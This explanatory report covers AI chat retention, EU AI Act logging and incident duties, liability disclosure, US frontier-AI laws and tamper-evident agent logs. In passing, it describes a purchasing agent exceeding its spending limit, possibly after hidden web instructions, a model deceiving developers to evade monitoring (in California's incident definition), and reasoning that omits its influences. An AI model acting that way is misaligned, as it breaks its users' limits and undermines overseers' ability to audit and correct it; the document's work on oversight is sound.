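In early December 2026 Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, which the court still had to approve. The company said users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This is a concession to the attorneys general, but the chats of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult may still go to the buyer. Someone also has to decide what happens to the minors' data that are not transferred. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that their families or the states need.

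### What deletion protects and what it destroys

A person who deletes a conversation might be hiding a medical problem from an employer or a crime from the police. The company usually can't tell which, and it may also benefit from the deletion if the conversation shows its product behaving badly. If Adam Raine had deleted each conversation the day he had it, those from the autumn of 2024 would have been gone from OpenAI's systems months before he died.

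Storing every conversation creates other risks. Stored conversations can be stolen, and OpenAI describes itself as one of the most targeted organisations in the world. Police can demand them with a warrant, and people in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the users can seek them too, as happened with ChatGPT conversations. The company's contractors may also read them. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

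Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, doubts that AI companies are well suited to defend their users' privacy. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", he says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. His criticism is a little unfair, because many users want to return to old conversations, but it is a good argument against keeping conversations that nobody wants, such as the chats of minors whom Character.AI no longer served.

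### Four remedies

| Remedy | When it helps | Cost to privacy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retention period for deleted chats | People discover the harm late | Everyone's deleted chats last longer | Evidence disappears when the period ends |
| Hold after a reported incident | Someone can identify the account | The company keeps one user's chats | It saves only what the company has not yet erased |
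| Access for heirs | The user has died | Relatives learn the user's secrets | It may not help victims who weren't the user |
| Independent custody | The company is a party to the dispute | Thieves have a second place to attack | Someone still has to decide what to store |

The first two remedies depend on each other. Suppose a chatbot gives a man dangerous advice about his heart medicine on 10 March. He deletes the conversation on 12 March and dies on 1 June. On 20 July his sister learns that he had used the chatbot, and she asks the company to keep his records. If the company erases deleted chats after 30 days, this one was gone by 11 April, before he died. If it waits six months, the chat exists until 12 September, so a hold placed in July would preserve it.

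But a six-month rule would keep the deleted chats of hundreds of millions of people who have suffered no harm. A narrower rule could apply the longer period only to conversations that safety software has flagged as dangerous. If Adam Raine had deleted his chats, this rule would probably have helped his family. It would miss dangerous conversations that the software failed to recognise, and false alarms would keep some very private conversations for longer. The narrower rule still seems a better compromise than keeping everything or erasing everything after 30 days.

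A hold on one account intrudes far less than the order against OpenAI. The company would need to act on a credible report from a family, a doctor or the police, without waiting for a lawsuit. It should save its internal flags and the model version as well as the conversation, because the family can't recover the flags or the version from a phone.

The news organisations did not know which users had copied their articles, so a hold on named accounts would not have been enough. The agreement that ended the preservation order does include such a hold, on accounts linked to websites that the organisations had named, but they needed a random sample for the rest of their case.

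Giving heirs access would help families who can't unlock a dead relative's phone. But the user may have told the chatbot things they never wanted their parents to know, and the conversations may contain other people's secrets. Companies could let users choose in advance who may read their chats after their death. If the user hasn't chosen, a judge could read the conversations and release only those that are relevant to the death.

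Giving heirs access to a dead user's conversations would not have solved the problem for Suzanne Adams's estate, because the conversations belonged to the man who killed her. If he had survived, or his heirs had refused to share them, her estate would still have needed a court order. Victims and their estates should therefore also have a right to the relevant records, with a judge deciding what is relevant.

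Independent custody addresses the conflict of interest when the company being sued holds the only full record, as with the missing Tesla data. Once a legal hold is in place, the company could give an encrypted copy to a custodian and the key to the court. Neither the custodian nor the court could then read the conversations alone, and the company could not quietly change or delete them. If the company went bankrupt, the copy would survive and would not pass to whoever bought the platform. Depositing everyone's conversations this way would be unwise, because the custodian would become as attractive to thieves as the company.

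Companies may instead give up the ability to read conversations. In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would prevent even OpenAI from reading messages, although automated systems would still look for serious dangers. This would protect users if someone stole or bought the stored data. A family that could unlock the user's phone might still be able to read the conversations. But an estate like Suzanne Adams's could win a court order and receive only text that nobody can decrypt.

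## Event logs, incident reports and the duty to hand over evidence

A court can order a company to hand over records only if the company has kept them. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act therefore requires companies to build in automatic logging, keep the logs and report serious incidents within days. But the EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. A new EU liability law, which helps injured people get evidence from manufacturers, will apply sooner, to products marketed after 9 December 2026.

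### What a high-risk system has to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use.

The article mostly leaves the provider to work out which events are relevant. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

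Even this minimum could leave an auditor unable to check for bias. Suppose a police camera wrongly matches ten women and ten men to a list of suspects. If 1,000 women and 10,000 men walked past, the error rate is 1% for women and 0.1% for men, but an auditor can't calculate these rates from a log of matches, because it doesn't show how many people walked past. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) mention in *Accountability Capture* that a British police force deleted the images of people its system had not recognised, to protect their privacy, and that this hindered checks on whether the system was fair. Keeping a count of the people scanned in each group would be less intrusive than keeping their images, although somebody would still have to classify each person.

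Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or for longer if the system's purpose requires it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

### Reporting a serious incident

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which run from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* adds the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes indirect harm.

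| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose an ambulance service uses a high-risk system to rank emergency calls. On 1 March 2028 the system ranks a call about chest pain as non-urgent, and the caller dies. The service notices the connection on 3 March. It must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor. If the deadline runs from 3 March, the provider has until 13 March to report and can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

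If the ambulance service can't reach the provider, it has to take over the provider's reporting duties. The law firm Freshfields says a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours.

The provider must also investigate and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. It doesn't have to wait for their permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair. A sensible provider would first save an exact copy of the faulty version, since an investigator may need to run the same call through it again.

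The provider must keep the logs from 1 March until at least September. That is long enough if someone notices the connection within days. But if the service only discovers in October that the system has been underrating chest pain all year, the provider may already have deleted the entries that would show when the fault began.

Some reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems such as ChatGPT, instead of a national authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lets the office order a company to retain data, and lets its inspectors enter business premises, copy records and demand explanations from staff. The office can also fine a company for misleading answers. An inspector with these powers is much better placed to get evidence than the family in the Key Largo crash, who had to find a file's name before they could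 obtain it.

### The delay and what applies meanwhile

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to log events and keep the logs. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a handful of countries had formally notified their main contact authority by the summer of 2026.

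Companies probably don't have to report incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act before December 2027, because the article, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but the law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules when lawmakers agreed on the delay. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also leaves high-risk systems out of the enforcement that began in August 2026.

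Companies still lack final instructions on what to report. The European Commission published a draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but according to the Future of Privacy Forum it had not published the final version by the following summer.

Some systems may remain exempt from the rules for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the ambulance software first went on sale in November 2027, its provider might have had no duty to log the call or report the death in March 2028. The exemption makes sense for a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory, but it is awkward for software updated every few weeks, because someone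 has to decide which updates are significant and the provider has a reason to say that none are.

The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models did take effect on time. Providers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines similar to those in Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. So a company may currently have to report an incident involving a powerful chatbot but not one involving a program that ranks emergency calls.

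### Evidence in a claim for compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. But the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is difficult if the manufacturer holds all the records.

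Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to hand over the relevant evidence it has. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also make the defendant present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is several million lines of logs.

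If the defendant does not disclose the required evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption but would generally need evidence to do so. It therefore has much less reason to withhold a damaging log. The claimant may still have to show that the log exists.

Under the directive, courts must also presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives missing logging equipment as an example. A claimant could use this presumption against a high-risk system that lacks the logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act, but only once Article 12 applies.

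A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but a provider may be allowed to delete its logs after six months. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a lawful deletion would probably not trigger the presumption. The claimant might then rely on another provision, for cases that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. Under that provision, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. This could help against an opaque model even when the defendant has disclosed everything.

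The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the claimant did not use for work. A refused contract is none of these, so the directive would not have helped CK, the Austrian customer whom a phone company turned down because of her credit score. Older products remain under the previous directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosure.

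### Incident reports and audits in three US states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, whatever people use them for. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

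- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

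This definition is surprisingly narrow in places. Stealing a model's weights does not trigger the duty until somebody is hurt, although a warning would be most useful soon after the theft. The death of one user after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not trigger it either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

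| Law | Main duty | Time allowed | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Probably December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
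| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Once a year | Audits from 2028 |

New York's shorter deadline will produce earlier warnings, but developers will understand less about the cause when they write their reports. The EU accepts an incomplete report first, which seems better than choosing between speed and detail.

An auditor can search a developer's records for incidents that the developer missed or decided not to count. None of the reporting duties can uncover these, because a developer reports only what it has noticed and recognised as an incident. How well this works will depend on whether Illinois's auditors can see the logs themselves or only the developer's summaries.

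### How a tamper-evident log works

An auditor who receives a log also needs to know whether anyone has changed it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs but does not mention protection against tampering. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs among its compliance checks, but takes this check from a manual for auditors.

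A common method uses hashes, the short fingerprints that also identified Tesla's missing crash file. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the text of that entry and the hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *i* is the entry number. Each hash depends on the previous one, so the entries form a chain.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy office equipment, and the agent spends more than it was allowed to. To keep the arithmetic short, this example hashes only the number in each log entry. The hash function *H* multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

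| | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager sets a limit of €300 | 7 × 0 + 300 = 300 | 300 |
| 2 | Agent orders a printer for €480 | 7 × 300 + 480 = 2,580 | 580 |
| 3 | Agent makes payment number 615 | 7 × 580 + 615 = 4,675 | 675 |
| 4 | Seller confirms order number 904 | 7 × 675 + 904 = 5,629 | 629 |

An employee who wants to hide the overspending changes the price in the second entry from €480 to €280. An auditor then recalculates the chain from the beginning:

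| Entry | Hash in the log | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 580 | 380 |
| 3 | 675 | 275 |
| 4 | 629 | 829 |

The hashes stop matching at entry 2, so the auditor knows where to look. Nobody touched entries 3 and 4, but their hashes depend on entry 2, so they no longer match either. If the employee also replaces 580 with 380, the first mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every hash from entry 3 onward.

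The function in the example is weak, because a price of €1,480 would give the same three digits as €480 and the chain would not reveal the change. Real systems use a much stronger function, such as SHA-256, which turns the whole text of an entry into a hash of 64 characters. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash.

### What the chain misses

If the employee does recalculate the whole chain, the log ends in 829 and every hash matches. An auditor who has only this log can't tell that anyone changed it. But if the company sent the last hash, 629, to someone outside on the day of the purchase, the auditor can compare it with 829 and see that someone changed the log.

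The same precaution also reveals whether someone has cut off the end of the log. Without entries 3 and 4, the chain is still valid, but it ends in 580. If the company sends out the hash only once a day, at midnight, an employee can rewrite that day's entries until then without leaving a trace.

A chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the agent first tried to buy a €900 printer but the software logs only successful orders, the auditor will not learn of the attempt. Numbering the entries does not help, because the unrecorded attempt never received a number.

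A chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software logs a price of €280 for a €480 printer, the chain will preserve the wrong price. To find the error, the auditor would need a record from someone else, such as the seller's invoice or the bank statement. Having separate software write the log also helps, because a faulty or manipulated agent then can't control what goes into it.

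Privacy law can require a company to delete a customer's details, but deleting them from an old entry breaks the chain just as fraud does. The company can avoid this by storing the details separately and putting only a hash of them in the log. It should add a long random number to the details before calculating the hash, since otherwise someone could try likely names until one produced the same hash. When the customer asks for deletion, the company erases the details and the random number, and the chain stays intact.

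Companies must also decide which events to log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging people's decisions as well as technical events. In one of its hypothetical cases, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. At many organisations, the records that would explain such a mistake are scattered across software tools, configuration files and emails. The researchers have released software that keeps these records in one place, but a manager still has to give an honest reason for each approval.

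### How record-keeping changes people's work

Chappidi and colleagues studied what happens to an organisation when it has to keep such records. They build on a 1993 theory by Philip Agre, who argued that before a computer can track work, an organisation has to divide the work into steps the computer can record, and then get people to work in those steps. Employees start to pay attention to the tracking as well as the work. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture" when the records are meant to hold an organisation to account.

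For example, some companies track office attendance by how often employees tap their cards at the entrance, so some employees tap in, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. The record of card taps was accurate, but it had stopped being a good measure of who was working in the office.

To look for such effects around algorithmic systems, the researchers recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. From these, they selected 100 people from 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, and asked them about record-keeping at their organisations.

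| Finding | Share of the 100 respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It also keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade it | 23% |
| The organisation uses the records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
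| It has to record things it would prefer not to | 16% |

Of the 58 who reported changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. Others described staff who became less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". One respondent had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit. A chained log would have recorded both sets of changes, provided the staff could not switch it off.

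The survey is good evidence that these things happen, but weak evidence of how often. The respondents were volunteers on a website, most had five years' experience or less, and they described their colleagues' behaviour as well as their own. Many of the records they had in mind were probably ordinary business records, since only 31% said their organisation kept records to comply with laws or regulations. The researchers did not test whether the records helped anyone find a fault, so the survey can't show whether the benefits were worth the burden.

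The risk to oversight still seems real. The EU AI Act relies on people to supervise high-risk systems, and a log can record that a supervisor clicked "approve" without showing whether they read anything. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes recording more about how people and the system work together. But more detailed records of human supervision can make the supervision worse. If a hospital starts measuring how much its doctors edit an AI system's draft notes, some doctors will make pointless edits.

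### The case for fuller logs of agents

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue for much more detailed logs for AI agents. They do so in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An agent may take dozens of actions to complete one task, and their order and combination can cause harm even if each action was harmless alone. A log of only the final output would not show what caused the harm.

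They therefore want developers to log the agent's inputs, every tool it used, the settings and results for each, and its written reasoning, including plans it rejected. Each agent should also have a verifiable identity, so that investigators can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. This is hard because some systems create agents for single tasks and delete them minutes later. If several companies' agents work together, whoever runs the software that co-ordinates them has to keep the records consistent.

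In the printer example, a fuller log might show that the agent read a web page with hidden instructions to ignore spending limits, or that the purchasing software never gave it the €300 limit. Investigators cannot distinguish between these causes from the four-entry log. The agent's written reasoning could provide a clue, but it should not be treated as a full account, since models often leave out what influenced them.

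Fuller logs also cost more to store and are more dangerous if someone steals them. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that logs can become targets because they contain users' inputs and details of the agent's tools. Chappidi and colleagues add that some mobile apps generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. A company could limit both problems by keeping the full logs for a few weeks and a shorter record of actions and approvals for years. If someone reports an incident, it could keep the full logs for longer.

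The survey's main objection is weaker for agents than for employees. Software can log an agent's every step without adding paperwork, and monitoring does not make an agent depressed. But the log also contains the requests and approvals of the people who use the agent, so a manager could read it to see who works slowly or asks foolish questions. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies against using such records for worker surveillance. For agent logs, a company could enforce the policy by hiding employees' names until someone opens an investigation, and by logging every request to see the names.
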